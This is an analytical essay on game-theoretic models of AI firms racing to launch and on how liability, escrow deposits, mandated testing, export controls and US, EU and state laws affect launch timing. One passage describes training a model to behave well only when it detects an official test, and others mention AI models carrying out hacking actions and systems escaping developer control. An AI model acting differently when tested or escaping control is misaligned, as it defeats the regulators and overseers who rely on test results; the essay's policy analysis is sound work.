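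Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. In an invented example of how this can happen, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and safety falls as more firms join the race.

| Number of firms | Probability that the first AGI is safe | Expected value if this firm builds it | Expected value if another firm builds it |
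|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 40 | −45 |
| 3 | 80% | 20 | −60 |
| 4 | 76% | 4 | −72 |
| 5 | 72% | −12 | −84 |

With five firms, winning the race has a negative payoff, but losing it has an even lower one. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race because others do, and because a catastrophe would affect them "whether they're in the market or not". The same reasoning produces Tan's suicide region, except that here competition itself has made the systems unsafe.

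If each firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. It also becomes safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. A likely reason is that firms use the extra resources to protect the prize when it is worth having, but to launch first when they are trying to avoid a worse outcome.

Bueno de Mesquita believes the model can explain why executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to match its rivals' speed, so a firm can want one for selfish reasons. The Harris School of Public Policy also reports that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should see its competitors slow down. Gan, however, finds that whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the contested prize relative to what else each laboratory stands to lose,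 and that in the main scenario a small act of restraint leaves their speed unchanged.

Gan also gives a reason to doubt that shared harm cancels out of a firm's decision. In Gan's model, a laboratory's research adds to the danger while it is under way, so slowing down makes the laboratory itself a little safer whatever the others do. With three equal laboratories, each creates a third of the total hazard, so the harm still counts in its decision, but at a third of its full weight. The next table separates this effect from that of the contest for first place.

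| Does being early help win the prize? | Share of the hazard from its own speed that a laboratory counts | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A third | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | All | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | A third | 0.33% | 12% |
| No | All (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The two forces multiply each other, because a firm that counts only a third of the risk needs three times as large a benefit to accept a month's delay.

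The probability of catastrophe rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own full hazard, individual laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five laboratories. The probabilities also depend on an assumed 75% at full speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find an effect in the same direction, although their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while each of Gan's keeps its own.

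### What happens if both can wait

Tan's cancellation compares leading with following at a moment when somebody is about to launch. It leaves out the possibility that both firms wait. Take again the two identical firms that can each launch now or in a year, and that split the market if they choose the same date. This time, their systems are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, and a catastrophe costs each firm the same amount however many systems are involved. One firm's expected payoffs are:

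| Harm to each firm | Both launch now | Only the rival launches | Only this firm launches | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −40 | 40 | 27.3 |
| 300 | −20 | −60 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 400 | −40 | −80 | 0 | 12.7 |

If the rival launches, this firm is better off by exactly 40 if it launches too, however large the harm, because the harm cancels out of the comparison. If the rival waits, the size of the harm determines whether this firm should launch. Launching gains it 12.7 if the harm is 200 but loses it 12.7 if the harm is 400. The running example's figure of 300 is exactly on the boundary, where launching and waiting are equally good for the firm.

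Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back survives, so the full expected damage counts against striking first and raises the threshold for doing so. With the numbers used above, that threshold would be 87.5 instead of 12.5. Tan says AGI is different because holding back gives no protection, but that is true only if the rival goes ahead.

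The harm cancels completely (apart from a year's discounting) only if the rival is certain to launch. A real firm is unsure what its rival will do, so the harm cancels only in part. In the calculation that gave 36%, a larger shared loss gives the firm more reason to wait. It should wait unless the rival's chance of launching first is above 28% if the loss is 200, 43% if it is 400 and 68% if it is 1,000. Tan leaves to future research both the best launch date and the value of the option to wait, so the model does not directly measure what another year of safety work is worth.

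Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the case where both hold back. Their report for RAND, a policy research organisation, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace of development. Whoever reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%:

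| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Only the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. When the cost is 30, a country wants to accelerate only if the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because it is stable for both to hold back and also for both to accelerate. The dividing line between the two games is a cost of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here. Once the other country has accelerated, joining it gains 16 in either row, as the cancellation implies.

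Tan replies that the RAND model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, rivals accelerate by default. The cancellation follows from this prediction about rivals. The prediction may be true, but a firm that sees its rival postpone training runs has reason to doubt it.

The RAND result also depends on the shared cost being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If one accelerating country caused a cost of 30 and two caused 50, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 14 by holding back and 10 by accelerating too. It should then hold back whether or not the rival accelerated.

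They also consider a longer race in which each round brings some income and AGI arrives unpredictably. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round and the shared cost is 10, restraint is stable only if it earns each country at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. For AI companies, accelerating alone probably earns more than restraint, since a faster developer has better models to sell before AGI arrives.

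### When the loss is large enough to restrain a selfish player

If both sides can hold back together, a large enough loss can make restraint rational for a player that cares only about itself. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple version of this argument. If nobody builds a superintelligent AI, both sides get nothing. A side that builds one alone either wins W or, with probability q, causes a disaster and loses L. If the other side holds back, it prefers to hold back too when q is above W / (W + L). That threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the fear of losing to the other side because that fear matters only when the other side builds.

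A reader of the essay objected that people in power might value winning very highly, because a successful AI could extend their own lives. That would raise W and the risk they would accept. The essay also assigns a value of zero to holding back. If waiting led to a safer launch later, as in the running example, holding back would be easier to justify.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find that a large enough loss can restrain a state even if its rival races. A state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system fully safe and accept a lower chance of winning. Between two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these results:

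| Loss from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do the same as the rival |
| Above 8.9 | Pause whatever the rival does |

A state that pauses while its rival races might still win, and would then win safely, so the harm does not cancel out when it compares pausing with racing. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but also lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the loss from a catastrophe is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the better odds of winning. In Tan's model, the firm that holds back has no such chance of winning, because its rival launches at once.

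A clear leader has more reason to pause. If one state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, it should pause once the loss reaches 1.4 times the prize, even if the laggard races. The laggard would race against a pausing leader unless the loss exceeded 3.6 times the prize, so between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the international race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes conditions in which two competing firms both stop advancing because the hazard has become too high. None of this shows that the players have reached that point. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven about the model of Roussel and colleagues, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh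 the costs.

Self-interest is less likely to restrain a company than a state, because a firm that cares only about profit can lose no more than it is worth, while a state can count the lives of its whole population as a loss. Under the essay's formula, a firm worth $1.25 trillion, like OpenAI, that expected to gain another $5 trillion by winning would hold back only if the risk of disaster were above 80%. Its directors would be more cautious only if they also counted the harm a catastrophe would do to themselves and everyone else.

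## Rules that change when it pays to launch

Governments can make a firm take account of harm that it would otherwise ignore. They can forbid a launch until the firm passes a test or gets a licence, or they can let the firm choose the launch date but change what it gains or loses by launching.

### Binding every rival or only one

In the earlier example of two identical firms competing for a whole market, fear of the other's launch could lead both to launch immediately and earn 10 each. A law that made every developer wait a year would raise each firm's earnings to 30.9.

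If the law binds only firm A, firm B no longer has to worry that A will launch first. B can use most of the year for safety research and launch just before A's ban ends, for an expected profit of nearly 61.8. The public still gets a safer system than an immediate launch would have provided, but the law gives B the market and leaves A with almost nothing. If a third firm, C, is also in the race and unrestricted, even the extra safety may disappear, because B and C each have to worry that the other will launch first.

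Mandatory testing has a further advantage over a simple wait because a firm can cancel the launch of a system that fails. With a perfect test, waiting a year was worth 72.7 to a firm with no rival, so it would test voluntarily. A firm with a rival would skip the test if the chance of being beaten were above about 73%, and requiring every firm to test removes that incentive.

A required safety test protects the public only if somebody acts on the result. A firm that would lose 300 from an unsafe launch will cancel it without being told to, but if an unsafe system would sell equally well and harm only other people, the firm will launch it anyway, and the rule will only have delayed the launch by the length of the test. Licensing deals with that case because the regulator can refuse to allow the launch.

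### Making the firm pay for an unsafe launch

Under liability rules, the firm still chooses when to launch. In the running example, an unsafe launch cost the firm 300. If damages raised that loss to 400, launching now would be worth 80 − 80 = 0, and launching after a year would be worth (92 − 32) / 1.1 = 54.5. The value of launching now falls by 20, while the value of waiting falls by only 7.3, because the safer system is less likely to incur the damages.

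| Firm's loss from its own unsafe launch | Launch now | Launch after a year | Chance of being beaten above which it should launch now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 76.4 | 21% |
| 200 | 40 | 69.1 | 42% |
| 300 | 20 | 61.8 | 68% |
| 350 | 10 | 58.2 | 83% |
| 400 | 0 | 54.5 | Never |

If its loss is 400, the firm gains nothing by launching today, so a rival can't hurry it. Liability has less effect on a firm with no rival. That firm waits two years whether its loss is 300 or 400, and waits a third only if the loss exceeds about 567. Liability therefore affects timing mainly by weakening the incentive to launch before a rival.

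Choi and colleagues calculate that the right liability is the firm's profit times D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe system and C is the benefit of a safe one to customers, both as multiples of that profit. For example, if the profit is 100, the benefit to customers is 300 and the total harm is 1,600, the liability should be 100 × 16/(1 + 3) = 400.

The firm should pay for a quarter of the harm because it receives a quarter of the benefit. The firm and society would then have the same limit on acceptable risk, which is 20% for an immediate launch in this example. If the firm had to pay for the full harm of 1,600, it would launch immediately only if the risk were below 5.9%. It would then postpone its launch from the second year to the third, although the second would be best for society.

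That rule makes the firms' combined interest match society's, but each firm may still gain by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend weakening the first-mover advantage, for instance with public support for open-weight models. They recommend giving academic researchers more computing power, too, so that developers' methods become less alike. Where these measures aren't enough, they favour direct regulation.

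Their formulas show that liability alone can sometimes stop the race. In their earlier example with a 75% share for the first firm, each firm lost 100 from an unsafe launch and both launched early. If the loss exceeded about 123, neither would. When customers gain three times the firm's profit, a total harm of 400 leads to a recommended liability of 100, which is too low to stop the race, while a harm of 500 raises it to 125, which is enough.

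However, a firm can't pay more than it has, so one with assets of 250 will treat a liability of 400 as a loss of 250. Launching now is then worth 30 to the firm instead of 0, and it will launch now if the chance of a rival launching first is above 54%. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to wait, because the firm would pay the premium before launching. A fair premium for damages of 400 would be 80 today and 32 after a year of safety research. But an insurer would have to be willing to sell the policy, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate cover.

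### Tan's two remedies

In Tan's model, harm that both players suffer does not affect the launch decision, but damages that only the leader pays do, as does giving the loser a share of the prize. The next table uses the earlier values of 10 for the launch cost, 80% for safety and 300 for the harm to each player. In every row, the two players together break even at a prize of 162.5.

| Remedy | Prize at which each player tries to launch first | Prize at which the leader breaks even |
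|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Leader liable for 300 | 87.5 | 162.5 |
| Leader liable for 600 | 162.5 | 237.5 |
| Loser receives 40% of the prize | 62.5 | 145.8 |
| Loser receives about 46% | 162.5 | 162.5 |

Tan's "double liability rule" sets the leader's liability at twice the harm to one player, because a catastrophe harms both. With these numbers, liability of 600 raises the launch threshold to 162.5, the point at which a launch benefits the two players combined.

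But the rule leaves the gap between the two thresholds in the table at 75, although Tan's wording suggests that it closes the gap. The leader's break-even point rises too, because the leader includes the damages when it calculates its expected profit. At a prize of 200, for example, the leader expects to lose 30 after allowing for liability, but it still launches because it would lose 60 by letting the other player go first. The rule does remove the range of prizes in which a launch loses money for the two players combined.

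Sharing the prize does close the gap. Tan's formula for the loser's share is the expected harm to one player, divided by the launch cost plus twice that harm. Here it gives 60/130, or 46%, and at that share all three thresholds equal 162.5. The share has to be close to this figure to have much effect, since 40% still leaves a wide gap. If the harm were 3,000, the required share would be 49.6%. At exactly half, nobody wants to launch first, because the follower receives as much as the leader without bearing the launch cost. Tan prefers to err toward too large a share, because that risks a recoverable delay in the benefit rather than global ruin.

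It also matters who receives the money. Tan borrows the idea from the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues under which AI companies would share extraordinary profits for the common good. If the winner gave 46% of its prize to the public and nothing to its rival, the launch threshold would rise only from 12.5 to 23.2. To slow a race, the money has to make losing less costly for rivals. Citizens may find it odd to reward a company for coming second, and a firm that owned the first AGI might be hard to hold to its promise to share.

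### A disaster that no court survives

Damages awarded after a catastrophe can't deter a firm that expects neither itself nor the courts to survive it. Tan therefore proposes that the developer put money in escrow, or in a catastrophe bond, before launching. The developer would forfeit the money if it launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong.

The leader would pay this forfeit for every uncertified launch, whereas it pays the liability in Tan's equations only if the system turns out to be unsafe. A certain loss deters more than a 20% chance of the same loss, so the forfeit can be smaller than the liability. That makes the proposal more practical than it looks, although Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. In the example, a forfeit of 120 would raise the threshold to (10 + 120)/0.8 = 162.5. Liability of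 600 would raise it to the same level, because a 20% chance of losing 600 is an expected loss of 120.

Such a deposit amounts to a licence requirement that a firm can pay to ignore. Its effect depends on what the certificate requires, because a certified developer gets its money back. A firm that expects a prize of 1,000 would forfeit the 120 and launch anyway. Tan acknowledges that a firm could rationally forfeit the deposit to gain dominance, so the proposal combines the deposit with prize-sharing.

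Tan also argues that ordinary liability gives some protection against extinction. The same misalignment could cause a survivable accident or a fatal one, and the developer can't tell in advance which, so work that prevents the smaller accident also makes the larger one less likely. This is plausible for a system that ignores instructions in both small and large matters, but less convincing for one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to act without restraint, because that system might not cause any small accidents that would lead to liability.

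### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Liability's effect on the decision to launch depends on how much the developer expects to pay. Suppose a release would earn the developer 100 but do 1,000 of harm to other people if the system proved dangerous. The regulator puts that risk at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 50, so it launches. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 200, which exceeds the earnings by 100.

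The regulator could instead charge 200 in advance, based on its own estimate, which would stop this release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the trial before release is the harder problem. A developer that expects good results values a trial more and wants to include more users. Under their formula, with one assumption about how quickly a trial yields information, a developer that values the results twice as much relative to the trial's cost wants a trial four times as large. If the regulator thinks 250,000 users would be right, this developer wants a million.

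A single tax rate per user can't lead every developer to run a trial of the right size. A rate high enough to restrain the most optimistic developer leads a more cautious one to test on too few people. The regulator could correct for this by adjusting the rate to each developer's beliefs, but it can't observe those beliefs, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to lower their tax.

A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. In the model, every developer wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so each fills its quota of 250,000 users whatever it believes. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. The limit also works when developers can't afford to pay for the harm they cause.

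The result relies on judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is the better judge, the same rule will hold back good systems, and Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them only a little. Their model also has a single developer, so it doesn't cover the case where one firm runs a restricted trial and its rival doesn't. The case for approval was less clear in an earlier version of the paper, where Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

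### Thirty days for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

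The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", who get early access to help secure critical infrastructure. An analysis in Just Security therefore disputes press accounts of a 30-day review before public release. According to the analysis, the government and a developer could limit a model to the partners indefinitely.

The loss from a month's delay depends on the competition. If a rival has a 9% chance of launching in any given month, a launch worth 20 today is worth about 18 after a one-month delay and less than 15 after three months, assuming the firm doesn't use the time to make its system safer. The loss shrinks if rivals also submit their models for government testing. Most of the leading American developers already had testing arrangements with the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported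 new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, alongside existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In August the administration agreed on a framework for these reviews with the main companies but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That leaves less other work to do during the month-long review, so the review is more likely to delay the launch. The company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. If so, the framework could also delay internal deployment, which few other rules do.

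Open-weight models appear to be exempt from review. Since they have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months, a 30-day review alone would not make the leaders lose their lead, though repeated or longer reviews might.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so on paper a developer can refuse the review and launch when it likes.

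### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government also turned to export controls. The Commerce Department placed them on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had gone on sale three days earlier, and on its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. It also reports that Anthropic had given officials a preview of Fable 5 before release and had worked with them to reduce the risks.

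The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the company responded by blocking everyone. Anthropic attributed the directive to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement carried in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return gradually and that US organisations could use Mythos 5. Access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began.

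The controls came after the launch, so they didn't directly delay it, but they made launching against the government's wishes riskier. If a firm thought an unapproved launch had a 30% chance of ending in a withdrawal that would lose it 10, its expected loss would be 3, more than the 2 or so it would lose by waiting a month. This can make a voluntary review hard to refuse. But Anthropic had cooperated beforehand and still lost access to its market, and a firm has less reason to wait for a review if passing it gives no protection.

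The directive also applied to only one firm. It required a licence for the two Anthropic models by name, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether export law allowed that. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

However, OpenAI also faced a delay. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request therefore delayed OpenAI's general launch by about 12 days, and Fable 5 was on its way back a week before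 OpenAI was cleared.

The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of Trump, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, came to a similar view of the Anthropic directive. The GPT-5.6 case supports this view, because a developer with a finished product and a launch date changed its plans. The case doesn't show what would happen if a company refused. It also doesn't show that the public became safer, because neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what they learned or fixed during those days.

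### Europe, California and New York

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Choi and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the Commission had proposed postponing parts of the Act until 2027, but the proposal mainly concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment, not the duties on general-purpose models.

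The EU AI Act can delay a launch in Europe if a developer hasn't finished its evaluations, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. However, the Act is further from Guerreiro and colleagues' ideal two-stage policy than they suggest. They compare that policy to the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision, but companies choose whether to enter a sandbox. The Act doesn't require a trial, or a decision based on the trial's results, before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

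California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state cannot block a release, and fines of up to $1 million per violation would hardly affect the timing of a launch worth billions. The plan may affect timing more, because a developer that has promised not to release a model until it passes certain tests would now break the law by releasing it before then to beat a rival. But this also gives developers that expect a close race a reason to promise less.

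New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers mostly to plan and report. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was removed in negotiations with the governor.

Reporting rules can still affect timing by revealing how close competitors are to launching. Tan argues that reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to rush while every firm is far from launching. A firm that knows its rival can't launch within a year can wait and collect the full 61.8. If monitoring shows that the rival is weeks away, the firm may rush out an unsafe system.

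### Rules that are too early or too vague

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies real options theory to governments. A legislature can pass a law now or wait until it knows more, and a hasty law gives up the option to wait. Rinehart adds that existing law covers much of what AI companies do, and counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents.

The argument holds for harms that people can notice and repair. If an AI tool misjudges loan applications, a regulator can study the cases and write a better rule next year. For catastrophic risks, Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if there's time to act on the warning. A government that waits until a system has escaped its developer's control may no longer be able to regulate it.

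Badly designed deadlines can also bring a launch forward. If a rule due in a year will cost the firm in the running example 50 but exempt systems already on sale, waiting is worth (68 − 50)/1.1 = 16.4, and the firm does better to launch now for 20. This shortens the safety research that the rule was meant to encourage. Applying the rule to existing systems too would remove the advantage of launching before it takes effect.

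The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that withdrawing a model three days after launch, based on third-party claims, brings the regulatory paralysis that the administration had promised to avoid. A firm that can't predict such sudden decisions may postpone a safe system along with an unsafe one. Investors may demand a higher return for the added risk, which would make long safety programmes harder to finance.

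Secrecy about the American framework adds to the uncertainty. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the public still did not know in mid-October which models it covered. Officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" even when briefing companies, according to Nolan's source. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models with the government's approval, which they may have no way to obtain.

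An unclear standard also weakens the incentive to do safety work. If a year of research raises the chance of approval from 50% to 90%, the firm has a strong reason to do it. If the chance stays at 50% however much research the firm does, it may do better to spend the money on lobbying.

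## Delaying, relocating or redesigning to avoid regulation

A firm can also legally avoid a rule by arranging its business so that the rule does not apply to it. Suppose a law requires developers to test for biological misuse before they sell any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. A firm complies if it runs the tests and fixes the problems they reveal, and avoids the law if it keeps its training just below the threshold. Training a bigger model and misreporting the computing power used would break the law, while asking the legislature to raise the threshold would be lobbying.

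In Gries and Naudé's model, research to comply with a rule and research to bypass it can both justify a delay by raising potential profit, but their effects on safety can be very different. A firm makes an AI model safer by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a biological attack, but not by fitting the same abilities into a model that falls below a legal limit.

Research can even help a firm break the law. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. A developer could similarly spend months training a model to behave well only when it detected an official test. That delay would make the public less safe, because the regulator would trust the result.

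### Launching before a rule, or waiting for a weaker one

A new rule that exempts products already on sale gives a firm a reason to hurry, but the reason may be weak. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get the two extra years that the EU's AI Act gave existing models to comply. OpenAI apparently didn't think the extra time was worth launching a week earlier, perhaps because the European Commission could not fine anyone under the Act for another year and OpenAI had already agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice.

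The hope of a weaker rule, by contrast, can give a firm reason to delay. Suppose a system would earn 100 whenever the firm launched it, and complying with the present rule would cost 30. Launching now is worth 70. If there is a 50% chance that the legislature will repeal the rule within a year, then at a 10% discount rate waiting a year is worth (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70)/1.1 = 77.3. Waiting is better than launching now if the chance of repeal is above 23%.

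But if whoever launches first takes the whole market, a 10% chance of being beaten by a rival is enough to make the firm launch now, because waiting for repeal gains it only 7.3. In the running example, the firm that used its year for alignment research could accept a chance of up to 68%, because the research tripled the value of its launch.

The rule may also become stricter. If repeal and a doubling of the compliance cost are equally likely, waiting is worth 63.6 and the firm should launch at once. California has moved in both directions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the state's frontier AI law after the technology industry lobbied against it. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose and only required them to explain whether and how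 they manage catastrophic risks.

Fourteen months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and for state powers to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has not adopted these proposals, but a developer that postponed a launch in 2025 in the hope of still weaker rules would now have to plan for much stronger ones.

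### Products withheld from Europe

A firm can rarely escape European rules by moving its headquarters or data centres, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. To avoid the Act, a firm has to stay out of that market, or at least enter it later.

Several companies have kept AI products out of the EU for a time. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU that June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of personal data in the EU, objected that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch until July. By then it had given users more information and more control over their data and had agreed to report back to the regulator.

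Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024, after the same regulator asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta called the request a step backwards for European innovation and said that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. The regulator welcomed the pause. Meta released a more limited version in March 2025 and began training on European posts that May, after making it easier for users to object.

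Meta went further with its open-weight models. In July 2024 it told Axios it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The Llama 3.2 licence then did not let European individuals and companies use those models directly, though Europeans could still use products other firms built with them.

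In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. It said this competition law might force it to open its products to other companies in ways that endangered users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple had in effect admitted that the features would disable competition. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch.

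The size of the possible fines helps explain such caution. Under the Digital Markets Act, they can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU could therefore lose half a year's European revenue. If it thought a new feature had a 20% chance of bringing the maximum fine, the expected fine would be a tenth of its annual European sales, which may be more than the feature would earn there.

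The companies had an interest in blaming the rules, since publicly announcing that Europeans will miss out is also a way to lobby. Part of Apple's delay might have happened anyway, because it introduced the features one language at a time. But the Irish regulator intervened directly in the Google and Meta cases, and both firms changed how they handled personal data before they launched, so those delays were not only a way to avoid regulation.

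None of these cases involved the AI Act's duties on dangerous models, which didn't yet apply. They show that regulation can delay a product in one region by months while the firm launches on schedule elsewhere. Such a delay may protect Europeans from misuse of their data, but it would not protect them from a hacker in another country using the same system or from a system that had escaped its developer's control.

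### Keeping the system inside the firm

A firm can avoid a law on release by keeping its system internal. This postpones the launch, though it may speed up development. It is an expensive way to escape a light rule, because the firm gives up all the revenue from customers. If releasing a system would earn 40 and a required report would cost 2, the firm will publish the report. It would stay internal only if complying cost more than 40, or if the regulator was likely to refuse permission.

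According to 凤凰网, the charts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. This doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding regulation, because it may still have been testing the models or may have lacked the chips to serve them to customers. California's law also covers internal use.

A law that applies only to released models could miss attacks by unreleased ones, as the Hugging Face hack shows. A California State Assembly analysis quotes Hugging Face's account that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. One model was already public and the other was unreleased, so such a law would have covered only the public one.

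### Training below a legal threshold

Several laws treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it may be. They measure it in operations, single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Law | Threshold | Position of a model below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Basic duties such as documentation still apply, and the Commission can impose the stricter ones on an individual model |
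| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 operations | The developer owes no report on the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | The model is not a "frontier model" under the Act |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times Europe's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the strict duties in Europe but needs no report in California. Its developer may still have other duties in California because, according to the California Department of Technology, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, any model above the threshold. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

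Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of the most capable models on sale are therefore not "frontier models" under California's law. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the law counts operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. Anthropic's figure also includes them, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

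In a reply to that post, a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. Nesov's estimates also show how hard it is for outsiders to tell. A common approximation for the operations used in pretraining is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that are active for each token, times the number of tokens the model reads. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models had about 650 billion active parameters and read 120 tokens for each, which gives

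6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10^26

After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter. That gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations, so the estimate for the same models fell from three times the threshold to below it.

The disclosure exposes a weakness in the measure, but it is not evidence that Anthropic designed its models to escape the law. Cheaper training saves money with or without the law. If developers were designing around the threshold, many models would probably cluster just below it, but Anthropic said that many of its models were well below it. Anthropic also published its figures voluntarily. Internal documents showing that a firm had given up useful abilities to stay under the limit would be stronger evidence of avoidance.

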